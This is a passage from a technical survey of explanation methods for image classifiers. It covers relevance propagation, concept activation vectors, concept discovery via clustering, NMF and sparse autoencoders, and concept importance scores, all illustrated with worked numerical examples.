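Recent rules address this by holding some quantities fixed. *Playing the Network Backward* describes two approaches. In the first, conservative propagation and a 2026 method called DAVE treat the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants during the backward pass and send relevance only through the values. In the second, AttnLRP also passes relevance back through the softmax to the queries and keys. *Playing the Network Backward* uses the first approach. On ViT-B/16, its version scored 0.711 on a measure of how well the attribution localises the object, compared with 0.624 when ordinary gradients ran through the attention block. This is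 evidence that the maps are tidier, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful.

Fixing the attention weights also means that the heatmap leaves out how pixels influence those weights. Suppose a dog's ears cause the class token to attend to the muzzle, and the muzzle's value vector then raises the "dog" logit. The heatmap attributes this increase to the muzzle and none of it to the ears, even though the network might not have used the muzzle without them.

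The same compromise appears in Vision Mamba, a newer type of network that processes the patches as a sequence and multiplies its signals by gates computed from the input. Each multiplication would double the relevance, as in attention. Stefani and colleagues describe how MambaLRP avoids this by treating the gate as a constant and sending all the relevance through the signal. This keeps the total correct, but the parts of the input that opened the gate receive no relevance for doing so.

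## How concepts are found inside a network

An attribution method can score an image's pixels directly because they are already in the input, but concepts must first be found. Either a person chooses a concept and looks for the matching direction among the activations, or an algorithm searches the activations for recurring patterns.

### Concepts that people choose

To obtain a CAV for "striped", Kim and colleagues collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. They run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the products and predicts "striped" if the total exceeds a threshold. The CAV is the vector of these weights, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary where the total equals the threshold. The network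 does not change, and the concept need not be one of its classes. Some of the experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.

Users can check what a CAV has captured by sorting other images by how closely their activations align with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. A CAV can therefore pick up anything the example images have in common, including things the user did not intend. For closely related concepts, such as brown and black hair, the user can train the classifier on one concept against the other instead of against random images. This produces a relative CAV, which captures the difference between the two.

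The classifier will return a direction for any set of images, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and calculate the TCAV score each time. If the concept is meaningless, the scores should average about 0.5, so a statistical test rejects concepts whose scores do not clearly differ from that value. The test removes directions with no consistent effect on the class, but it does not prove that a direction that passes represents stripes rather than something else in the striped photographs.

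A person also has to think of a concept before testing it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, argue that this severely limits what anyone can discover, because the possible concepts are unlimited and people may choose the wrong ones.

### Clusters of image segments

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) needs only a trained classifier and some photographs of one class. In the experiments, 50 photographs per class were enough. ACE divides each photograph three times, aiming for 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the segments range from whole objects to parts and textures. It resizes each segment to the network's input size without preserving its proportions, then records the network's activations for it at a late layer.

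K-means clustering then groups segments with similar activations. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Asphalt, for example, forms a cluster because it appears in almost every picture of a police van, but grass from a single picture does not. ACE drops segments that lie far from their centre. The segments left in each cluster replace the example images that a person would otherwise have collected.

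Ghorbani and colleagues asked about 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. In a separate test, participants described each concept in one word, and on average 56% of them chose the most common word or a synonym. ACE's concepts evidently look coherent, but people agree less about what they show.

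Fel and colleagues, who developed CRAFT, object to three steps in ACE. It fills the area around each segment with a neutral value, which can affect the activation. It also assigns each segment to a single cluster, even if the segment shows several things, and it may lose information when it removes outliers.

### One problem with four constraints

In their 2023 comparison of concept methods, Fel and colleagues describe all automatic discovery as dictionary learning, a long-established problem in signal processing. Let A be a matrix with one row for the activation of each image and one column for each neuron. The task is to find two smaller matrices such that

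A ≈ UVᵀ.

The columns of V are the concept vectors, and together they form the concept dictionary. Each row of U holds the concept coefficients of one image. U and V minimise the sum of squared differences between A and UVᵀ, subject to a constraint that depends on the method.

An example layer with two neurons shows why the constraint matters. Suppose pictures of a dog's head have the activation (4, 0), pictures of grass have (0, 4), and pictures of a dog's head on grass have (4, 4).

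| Method | Constraint | Concepts in the example |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each image has exactly one concept, with a coefficient of 1 | (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), with "head on grass" as a separate concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Concept vectors are at right angles to one another | (0.71, 0.71), "head and grass together", and (0.71, −0.71), "head rather than grass" |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers in U or V | (1, 0), "head", and (0, 1), "grass" |
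| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U, and each image has at most K active concepts | "Head" and "grass" are enough if K = 2; "head on grass" needs its own vector if K = 1 |

All four methods can rebuild the example exactly, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them. K-means needs a new concept for every combination. In its favour, it replaces each activation with an average of real ones, so the reconstruction stays close to activations the network actually produces.

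PCA, which is closely related to singular value decomposition (SVD), provably has the lowest reconstruction error for a given number of concepts, but its concepts can be hard to interpret. In the example, a picture of grass alone contains 2.8 units of "head and grass together" and minus 2.8 units of "head rather than grass". PCA finds directions in which the data vary, so it can also miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of the class. Its reconstructions may contain negative values even at a layer where a ReLU has removed them all.

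NMF can only add concepts, not subtract them, so it tends to produce separate parts. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of factorisation within a framework called ICE. NMF did best on interpretability and fidelity to the network, in both computational tests and experiments with people.

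### CRAFT and its sub-concepts

CRAFT also uses NMF, but it works on rectangular crops instead of segments. Many modern networks see crops during training, so crops are less artificial inputs than segments surrounded by a neutral colour. Fel and colleagues take the crops from all images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because they aim to explain the network and not the labels. In a convolutional network, they average each crop's activation over all positions before factorising it, whereas ICE factorises the feature maps before this averaging.

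The algorithm computes the factorisation by alternating between two easier problems. It fixes V and finds the best non-negative U, then fixes U and finds the best V, and repeats. It reaches a solution that small changes cannot improve, though a better one may exist. For a new image, V stays fixed and the algorithm calculates only the coefficients.

The choice of layer affects which concepts emerge. Towards the end of a classifier, the activations of images from the same class become more alike, which helps to separate the classes but blends different concepts together. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT splits it as follows:

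1. Select the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the concept.
2. Record the activations of these crops at an earlier layer.
3. Apply NMF to the new activations to obtain sub-concepts.

The user can repeat these steps to build a hierarchy. To test the split, Fel and colleagues showed volunteers five crops and asked which one did not belong. Among 37 people without expertise, accuracy rose from 61% for concepts to 67% for sub-concepts, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.043). Among 36 machine-learning experts, it rose from 70% to 75%, but this could have been chance (p = 0.18). In another task, both groups judged the sub-concept a better fit for a crop than the parent concept about three times out of four. Splitting therefore seems to make concepts modestly more coherent.

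### How the early methods compare

In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF on the penultimate layers of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. The results for ResNet50 were as follows.

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Coefficients equal to zero | Instability | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
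| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 | 0.29 |

To measure instability, Fel and colleagues ran each method on different subsets of 1,000 images, paired up the concept vectors from the different runs, and measured how far apart the paired vectors pointed. Lower values are better in every column except the one for zero coefficients. The methods ranked in the same order for error and instability on the other two networks, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2.

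NMF looks like a good compromise, since its error is only slightly higher than PCA's and its concepts are far more stable. However, an error of 0.57 means that the part of the activations the concepts fail to reconstruct is more than half as large as the activations. Concept importance scores do not cover this remainder, which may also affect the output.

### Sparse autoencoders

NMF requires non-negative activations, but vision transformers produce negative ones. Variants such as Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF relax this requirement. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers first developed for language models, don't have this requirement. They also train on small batches of data, so they can cover a whole dataset instead of one class at a time. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs in *Archetypal SAE* on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. For DINOv2, a vision transformer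 trained without labels, each pass through the data included more than 250 million patch activations.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder calculates the concept coefficients from an activation a, typically as

u = σ(Wa + b),

where W and b are learned and σ sets most of the entries to zero. The decoder multiplies the remaining coefficients by the concept vectors and adds up the results. The dictionary usually has more concepts than the layer has neurons. The reason for this is superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things.

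Types of SAE differ mainly in how they keep the coefficients sparse:

- The original type adds a penalty for large coefficients. This also shrinks the coefficients that should remain.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each concept and sets coefficients below it to zero.
- A TopK SAE keeps the K largest coefficients for each input, whether the input is simple or complex.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps K per input on average over a batch, so a complex image can have more active concepts than a simple one.
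- A Matryoshka SAE learns nested dictionaries, with smaller ones inside larger ones.

Someone still has to choose K or the penalty strength. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE in which the number of active concepts depends on the input instead. It compares the activation with every concept vector, subtracts a threshold from the similarity scores and replaces negative results with zero. The sparsemax function sets the threshold so that the remaining values add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a threshold of 0.35 and leave two active concepts, with coefficients of 0.55 and 0.45. Scores of 1.8, 0.2 and 0.1 give a threshold of 0.8 and leave only one. On text from the language model GPT-2 Small, with 3,072 concepts, the normalised reconstruction error was 0.005, compared with 0.014 for a TopK SAE. The lower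 error does not show how closely the concepts match what people would recognise in an image.

### Dictionaries that change between runs

SAEs rebuild activations better than the older methods at the same level of sparsity, but training the same SAE twice can yield quite different concepts. Fel and colleagues measured this in 2025 by changing only the random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting values. They paired the concept vectors from two runs to make them as similar as possible, then averaged the cosine of the angle between the vectors in each pair. A value of 1 means identical dictionaries. (The 2023 table measures instability, so there lower values are better.)

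With 2,000 concepts for DINOv2, TopK SAEs explained 90% of the variance in the activations but had a stability of only 0.54. Semi-NMF had a stability of 0.93 but explained just 67% of the variance. For the second most important "rabbit" concept in one run, the closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. Fel and colleagues suggest that a stability of about 0.5 means, roughly, that half the concepts reappear in a new run and half are entirely new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every vector had turned by 60 degrees, so stability alone does not measure how many concepts are lost.

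Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network from different random starting values can learn different concepts. This makes it a problem to treat the concepts as the network's own, since any difference must come from the SAE. Many dictionaries can rebuild the activations about equally well, and the starting values help determine which one training finds.

Fel and colleagues' solution, the archetypal SAE, requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version, which allows a small deviation from the average, explained 89% of the variance in the DINOv2 activations, almost as much as the TopK SAE, and had a stability of 0.93.

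Some of this stability comes from the initialisation. In the published pseudocode, every dictionary starts as a selection of the cluster centres, so two runs that share those centres begin with the same concepts. Stable concepts can also be wrong, since a method could produce the same error every time.

Two further tests measure correctness more directly. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and gave the SAE exactly as many concepts as there were kinds of object. They checked whether each kind of object had a concept that was active exactly when that object was present. Archetypal SAEs were about 95% to 96% accurate, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK SAEs. The second test compared the concepts with the weights that a classifier's last layer uses for each class. With 32,000 concepts for a ViT, the average alignment was 0.50 for a relaxed archetypal SAE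 and 0.29 for a TopK SAE. This advantage depended on the settings, and for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the relaxed archetypal SAE did worse than the TopK SAE when the dictionary had only 512 concepts.

### Comparing SAE concepts with human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on real photographs, which are messier than collages. The photographs came from two collections that people had already labelled. CUB contains photographs of birds with labels for details such as belly pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. The SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 concepts and worked on activations from DINOv2 and from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

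Klotz and colleagues first looked for SAE concepts that were active on the same images that carried a given label. One human concept may correspond to several SAE concepts. For instance, "striped belly" may be split into one for stripes and one for bellies. They therefore allowed combinations of up to three SAE concepts, and these matched the labels better than single concepts did.

A match can still be a coincidence. A concept that responds to water would match "webbed feet" fairly well if most birds with webbed feet were photographed on water. To check, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect. In the pairs based on CUB, called synCUB, a plain breast might become spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In synCOCO, one kind of object disappears from the scene. The score is higher if the matched concepts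 switch on when the generator adds their attribute and switch off when the attribute is removed.

On the bird pictures, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as their dictionaries grew, up to 2,048 concepts, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the response also declined in the largest dictionaries for all four types of SAE except Matryoshka SAEs. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. No SAE matched the labels nearly as well as linear classifiers trained directly on them, so the activations contain information about these attributes that the SAEs do not isolate as separate concepts.

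These results are a reason to distrust very large dictionaries, but a low score does not always mean that an SAE's concepts are bad, because the test does not count patterns that the network uses but nobody has labelled. The test also does not measure how strongly a concept is active, and none of the four types of SAE it covers is archetypal.

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels during training instead. Some of the SAE's units learn concepts the user specifies. For these, one outside model labels whether the concept is in the image and another marks its location. The remaining units train without labels and learn whatever else is needed to rebuild the activation. On photographs of faces, the units for facial concepts rebuilt the face more accurately than the background, while an earlier method without location labels rebuilt both about equally well. As with a CAV,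 this is evidence that a concept is present, but it doesn't show how important the concept is.

SAEs can also be used to test whether different networks share concepts. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) trained one shared dictionary for a ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP (another network that matches images with text), plus a private dictionary for each. The shared dictionary alone explained about 54% of the variance in the activations, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%, leaving 40% unexplained. Much of what the SAE captured can therefore be expressed in shared concepts.

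### Dependence on the probe dataset

Ramaswamy and colleagues objected in 2023 that concept-based explanations depend on the probe dataset, the images used to define or discover the concepts. The two-neuron example shows how this can happen even when the network stays the same. If every picture in the probe dataset shows a dog's head on grass, all the activations are (4, 4), and no method can separate the head from the grass. Small variations do not necessarily help. If the activations are (4, 3) and (3, 4), NMF can rebuild them exactly from "head" and "grass", or from two different mixtures of them.

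For concepts that people choose, this dependence is partly intentional. Kim and colleagues want users to define "striped" with their own examples, and a different set of examples may define a different concept. That defence does not work for automatic methods, which are supposed to reveal what the network has learned.

In stability tests, K-means and NMF found similar concepts in different subsets of ImageNet, with instabilities of 0.08 and 0.14 on ResNet50. SAEs were less stable. When Fel and colleagues changed 5% or 10% of the training data, they saw a trend similar to the one they had found with new random seeds. But subsets of one collection share its biases, such as a tendency to show dogs on lawns, so agreement between them does not show that photographs from another source would lead to the same concepts. Until someone has checked this for a given network, it is safer to treat a list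 of concepts as a description of how the network represents a particular set of images.

### Directions that mislead

Even with good example images, a CAV can point in the wrong direction. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) distinguish the decoding direction, which best detects a concept, from the encoding direction, in which the concept changes the activation. A linear classifier learns the decoding direction, which has to avoid anything that would interfere with detection.

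Suppose that in a layer with two neurons, each unit of "striped" adds (1, 0) to the activation and each unit of image brightness, which is unrelated to stripes, adds (1, 1). The first neuron alone is a poor detector of stripes because it also responds to brightness. Subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the brightness, so the best classifier's weight vector, the CAV, is (1, −1).

Suppose that the logit for some class equals the value of the second neuron. Stripes have no effect on this logit. But a small step along the CAV lowers the second neuron's value and therefore the logit, so the user would conclude that stripes count against the class. A step along the encoding direction, (1, 0), leaves the logit unchanged. Retraining the classifier with new random images would not reveal the mistake, because it would find roughly the same direction every time.

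Doumanoglou and colleagues follow earlier work by Pahde and colleagues in using the encoding direction to test a concept's influence. A formula estimates it from the classifier's output z = w · a, where w is the CAV:

s = cov(a, z) / var(z).

The covariance measures how each neuron's activation varies with the detected amount of the concept. In the example, z is exactly the amount of "striped". The first neuron rises by 1 for each unit of z and the second does not vary with z, so the formula gives (1, 0). The paper's own method learns both directions for each concept without labels. The paper reports that this method recovered the true pairs of directions in artificial data and often scored substantially better than PCA and NMF on measures of interpretability in real networks.

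The correction assumes that other influences on the activation are independent of the concept. If striped things tended to be photographed in bright light, brightness would correlate with z, and the estimate would again include some of the (1, 1) direction. The concept vectors in a dictionary are closer to encoding directions even without this correction, because the activation is a sum of them. An SAE uses its encoder weights to detect concepts and separate decoder vectors to rebuild the activation. A decoder vector can still point the wrong way, because concepts that usually occur together can be merged into one vector.

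## How attribution methods score concepts

A concept dictionary describes what an activation consists of. Attribution methods designed for pixels can then measure how much each concept contributes to the output, because they work for any kind of variable.

### From pixels to concept coefficients

In their 2023 comparison of concept methods, Fel and colleagues cut the network in two, f(x) = g(h(x)), and replace the activation a = h(x) with its reconstruction from the dictionary V. If u lists the concept coefficients of one image, the output becomes

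y = g(uVᵀ).

The variables are now the coefficients. An attribution method applied to this function gives each coefficient a score, which is the importance of the corresponding concept for that image.

| | Scoring pixels | Scoring concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Function | f(x) | g(uVᵀ) |
| Variables | Pixel values | Concept coefficients |
| Common baseline | A black or blurred image | All coefficients at zero |
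| Number of variables | 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image | Often about ten per class, but thousands in a sparse autoencoder |
| What has to run | The whole network | Only the part after the cut |

Having fewer variables makes some computationally heavy methods practical. With ten concepts, occlusion takes ten extra runs of g, and exact Shapley values take 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A sparse autoencoder has far more concepts, but only a few have non-zero coefficients in any one image, and removing the others changes nothing because they are already at the zero baseline.

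Zero is also a clearer baseline for a concept than black is for a pixel, at least with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), where a coefficient of zero means the concept is absent. It is less clear with principal component analysis, where coefficients can be negative. Off-manifold inputs remain a problem. An activation without its "wheel" component may be one no photograph would produce, and g may respond to it unpredictably.

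The output doesn't have to be a logit. Fel and colleagues mention the similarity between an image and a sentence as another possible target.

### The gradient behind the TCAV score

TCAV is several years older than this framework, but its score fits into it. For a concept activation vector v of length 1, Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity of a class to the concept as the rate at which the logit changes when the activation moves in the direction of v:

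S(x) = ∇g(a) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

The connection with concept coefficients follows from the chain rule. In the reconstruction u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ, raising uᵢ by a small amount ε moves the activation by εvᵢ. The derivative of the output with respect to uᵢ is therefore the dot product of vᵢ and the gradient at the reconstructed activation. This derivative is the concept version of a saliency map. It is also Kim and colleagues' sensitivity, except that TCAV takes the gradient at the real activation, since a user who has chosen a single concept has no dictionary for reconstructing it.

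The score uses only the sign of the sensitivity. A concept that raises the zebra logit by 0.01 per unit in every zebra image scores 1, while another that raises the logit by 10 per unit in 80% of the images and lowers it slightly in the rest scores only 0.8. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for the size of the sensitivities.

ACE and ICE also rank their concepts by TCAV score. *ConEx* (2026) falls back on this score in its comparisons when a concept method provides no scores for individual images. All images of a class then share the same ranking of concepts.

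### Sobol indices in CRAFT

Fel and colleagues dropped the gradient when they designed CRAFT. Their reason was that the gradients of neural networks are noisy, and that the noise gets worse the further the chosen layer is from the output. They measure importance with total Sobol indices instead, as follows:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept.
2. Multiply each coefficient by its number. A value of 0 removes the concept, and 1 leaves it unchanged.
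3. Rebuild the activation from the altered coefficients and run it through g.
4. Repeat this many times and estimate how much of the variation in the output is due to each concept.

If m is the vector of random numbers and ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, the index of concept i has the same form as for image regions:

Sᵢ = E[Var(g((u ⊙ m)Vᵀ) | all mⱼ with j ≠ i)] / Var(g((u ⊙ m)Vᵀ)).

The index includes the effects that a concept has only in combination with others, which a gradient at a single point can miss.

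Fel and colleagues compared the two scores by removing concepts in order of importance, then adding them in the same order, and recording the change in the logit. On more than 100,000 images, ranking concepts by Sobol index made the logit fall faster during removal and rise faster during addition than ranking them by TCAV score. They report the same result for concepts from principal component analysis and two other factorisation methods.

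### Shapley values in ConceptSHAP

Shapley values of the coefficients would divide up the logit of one image. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConceptSHAP, which instead divides up the accuracy that a set of concepts can recover over a whole dataset.

To measure this accuracy, Yeh and colleagues first reduce each activation to its similarities to the concept vectors. A small trained network turns these similarities back into an activation, and the rest of the original network classifies the result. The "completeness score" of the set is

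η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

A score of 1 means that the concepts are enough to match the network's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. (Integrated Gradients has a property that is also called completeness, but that one concerns the sum of the scores for a single output.)

The ConceptSHAP score of a concept is the average increase in the completeness score η when the concept joins the set, over all orders in which the concepts could join. Suppose a network is 90% accurate on two equally common classes, so chance is 50%. With "wheel" alone the accuracy is 70%, with "headlight" alone it is 80%, and with both it is 90%. The completeness scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. "Wheel" adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its ConceptSHAP score is 0.375. "Headlight" adds 0.75 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes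 second, so its score is 0.625. The two scores add up to 1. A per-class version uses only that class's images.

Shapley values can credit concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even, where each concept is present half the time. Anyone who doesn't know whether one of the concepts is present can only guess the output, so every incomplete set has a completeness score of 0. The full set scores 1, and by symmetry each concept gets an equal share. Yeh and colleagues point out that TCAV might miss these concepts, because it assumes that a small step towards a concept is enough to detect its effect.

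An experiment by Yeh and colleagues shows that a concept's contribution to accuracy over a dataset can differ from its effect on the output. They extracted four concepts, with a combined completeness score of 0.97, from a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One concept covered outright condemnation, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and another covered milder negative wording, such as "not" and "doesn't". Appending five typical phrases of the first kind to every test review lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases of the milder kind lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 compared with 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps to recognise weakly negative reviews, which the stronger one misses.

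ConceptSHAP scores also don't show the direction of a concept's effect on the prediction. The two concepts found in positive reviews scored 0.174 and 0.141, but these scores don't show that they push the prediction the opposite way from concepts found in negative reviews.

Finding concepts and scoring them are separate steps, so each can use a different method. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, gets its concept vectors from TCAV's linear classifiers and scores them with ConceptSHAP. It notes that both methods mainly describe a model's behaviour across a dataset, not its response to one input. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) made the same criticism of TCAV, ACE and ConceptSHAP, and proposed computing Shapley values for the concepts in a single image.

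### The other methods carry over

By 2023, concept methods had used only a small part of the available attribution methods. Fel and colleagues derived concept versions of seven more, including gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE. Each one follows from its pixel formula by substituting u for the image and g(uVᵀ) for the network. Integrated Gradients, for example, becomes

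IGᵢ(u) = (uᵢ − u′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g((u′ + α(u − u′))Vᵀ)/∂uᵢ dα,

where u′ is the baseline. With a baseline of zero, all concepts fade in together.

The formula in the main text of the 2023 paper has αu′ + (1 − α)(u − u′) instead of u′ + α(u − u′). This appears to be a slip, because the appendix gives the standard path. The two agree when the baseline is zero, as in the paper's experiments, but with any other baseline the printed path does not run from u′ to u.

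Occlusion and RISE hide concepts instead of image regions, by setting their coefficients to zero.

### A worked example at the last layer

At the penultimate layer, every one of these scores has an exact formula, because the logits are linear there. If w holds the weights for one class and b is the constant, the logit is

y = u₁(v₁ · w) + u₂(v₂ · w) + … + uₖ(vₖ · w) + b.

The product vᵢ · w is the effect of one unit of concept i. Multiplying it by the coefficient gives the concept's contribution. For example, an image might have three concepts, the class "sports car" and a constant of zero.

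| Concept | Coefficient | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Headlight | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Grass | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The logit is 3 + 2 − 2.5 = 2.5. The next table gives the scores from each method, with zero as the baseline for methods that require one. It also shows the logit after deleting the concepts one by one, starting with the highest-scoring one.

| Method | Wheel | Headlight | Grass | Logit after each deletion |
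|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5, −2.5, 0 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, Shapley values of the logit | 3 | 2 | −2.5 | −0.5, −2.5, 0 |
| RISE | 2.75 | 2.25 | 0 | −0.5, −2.5, 0 |
| Sobol indices | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | −0.5, 2, 0 |

The gradient ranks "headlight" first because it does not depend on how much of each concept is present. SmoothGrad gives the same scores, since noise does not change the gradient of a linear function. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, would score all three concepts zero.

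The gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the "wheel" vector were twice as long, its coefficient would be 1 instead of 2 and its effect per unit would be 3 instead of 1.5. The reconstruction, the logit and the contribution of 3 would stay the same, but the gradient would now rank "wheel" first. TCAV avoids this by giving every vector a length of 1.

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all recover the contributions. So do Shapley values of the logit, because a concept adds the same amount whichever concepts are already present. (The appendix of the 2023 paper gives the Integrated Gradients scores with an extra factor of one half, which would make them add up to 1.25 instead of 2.5 but would not change the ranking.) RISE scores are half the sum of the logit and the contribution, so the score for "wheel" is (2.5 + 3)/2 = 2.75. This shifts and compresses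 the contributions but keeps them in order.

Sobol indices square the contributions, since the variance of a quantity grows with the square of its size. The squares are 9, 4 and 6.25, or 47%, 21% and 32% of their total. Grass therefore ranks above the headlight, even though grass counts against the class. Deleting concepts in this order raises the logit from −0.5 to 2 at the second deletion.

Losing the sign matters less when nearly all the concepts favour the class. This may often be true of CRAFT's concepts, which all come from images that the network assigned to the class. If so, it would help explain why Sobol indices did well in CRAFT's comparison.

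TCAV compares poorly with other methods at this layer. The sensitivity to a concept is vᵢ · w, up to the length of the vector, which is the same for every image. It is therefore positive for all images of the class or for none of them, so a TCAV score computed on the logit can only be 1 or 0. In the example, "wheel" and "headlight" both score 1 and "grass" scores 0. TCAV cannot rank the concepts that favour a class, because they all score 1. A TCAV score computed on the class probability could lie between 0 and 1, because the sign of the sensitivity would then depend on how the concept affects the other classes to which the network gives substantial probability for each image.

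The noisy gradients that CRAFT criticizes aren't a problem at the last layer either, since the gradient of a linear function is constant. TCAV's problem at this layer is that it discards the coefficient and the size of the effect.

### Why four methods are optimal at this layer

Fel and colleagues adapted three common tests of attribution methods to concepts:

- Concept deletion sets coefficients to zero, starting with the most important concept, and records the output after each step. A lower curve is better.
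- Concept insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them, again starting with the most important. A higher curve is better.
- Concept fidelity removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size, and calculates the correlation between the drop in the output and the sum of the removed concepts' scores.

(The main text of the paper says that insertion proceeds in increasing order of importance, but its proof inserts the most important concept first, as the usual test does.)

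The paper proves that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal in all three tests when the dictionary describes the penultimate layer and the output is the class logit. Some other scores can do equally well.

The reason is that contributions add up. After n concepts are deleted, the logit equals the constant plus the contributions of the remaining concepts, so it is lowest when the deleted concepts have the n largest contributions. Ranking the concepts by contribution achieves this for every n, because the three largest always include the two largest. In the example, the lowest possible logit is −0.5 after one deletion and −2.5 after two. The same reasoning applies to insertion, where the logit goes from 0 to 3, then 5, then 2.5. Any method that ranks the concepts by contribution is therefore optimal for both tests. The published proof uses matroids, mathematical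 structures in which always taking the best available item is known to give the best total.

Perfect fidelity requires slightly more than ranking the concepts correctly. The drop in the logit equals the sum of the removed concepts' contributions, and every removed set has the same number of concepts, so the correlation is exactly 1 if each score equals the contribution multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. RISE scores have this form. In the example, the correlation is 0.94 for the gradient and 0.23 for the Sobol indices.

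The theorems have influenced the choice of method. Fel and colleagues later combined NMF at the penultimate layer with Integrated Gradients. *ConSim* (2025), which evaluates concept-based explanations by how well they help to predict a model's outputs, cites the result and uses gradient times input because it is simple and takes little compute. To score a concept for a whole class, it takes the concept's highest score among the examples the model assigns to that class. Unlike in TCAV, one example with a very high score can be enough to put a concept at the top.

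But the theorems are less informative than the word "optimal" suggests, because all three tests favor scores that reproduce the contributions, which in a linear model are weight times value. The theorems are a good reason not to use raw gradients or Sobol indices at this layer when the direction of an effect matters, but they don't help in choosing between the four optimal methods. They also don't establish whether the tests measure faithfulness.

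### Competing classes

The theorems concern the logit of one class, but a classifier's prediction depends on which logit is highest. Suppose in the example one unit of "wheel" adds 1.5 to the logit for "minivan", one unit of "headlight" adds 0.5, and one unit of "grass" subtracts 0.8.

| Concept | Contribution to "sports car" | Contribution to "minivan" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3 | 3 | 0 |
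| Headlight | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Grass | −2.5 | −4 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

"Wheel" contributes most to the sports car logit but does not affect the choice between "sports car" and "minivan". "Grass" lowers the sports car logit, but it favours "sports car" over "minivan" because it lowers the minivan logit even more. At this layer, the choice between two classes can be explained by attributing the difference between their logits. This difference is also a linear function of the coefficients, so the same four methods are optimal for it.

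Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, found that separate explanations of two similar classes can be almost indistinguishable. They apply attribution before extracting concepts, which reverses the usual order. For each of 500 images that the network assigns to a class, they use DeepLIFT to score the positions in an inner layer. They discard positions with negative scores, multiply the remaining activations by their scores and apply NMF to the result. They do not rank the four resulting concepts further because they assume that all of them matter to the class.

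To test an explanation, they join one typical crop for each of the four concepts into a single picture and check whether the network assigns it to the class. A ResNet50 did so for 911 of 1,000 ImageNet classes, even though they had excluded all crops that the network would have assigned to the class individually. Their method slightly outperformed CRAFT in this test. Success shows that the concepts together are enough to produce the prediction, but the network may not rely on them in ordinary photographs of the class.

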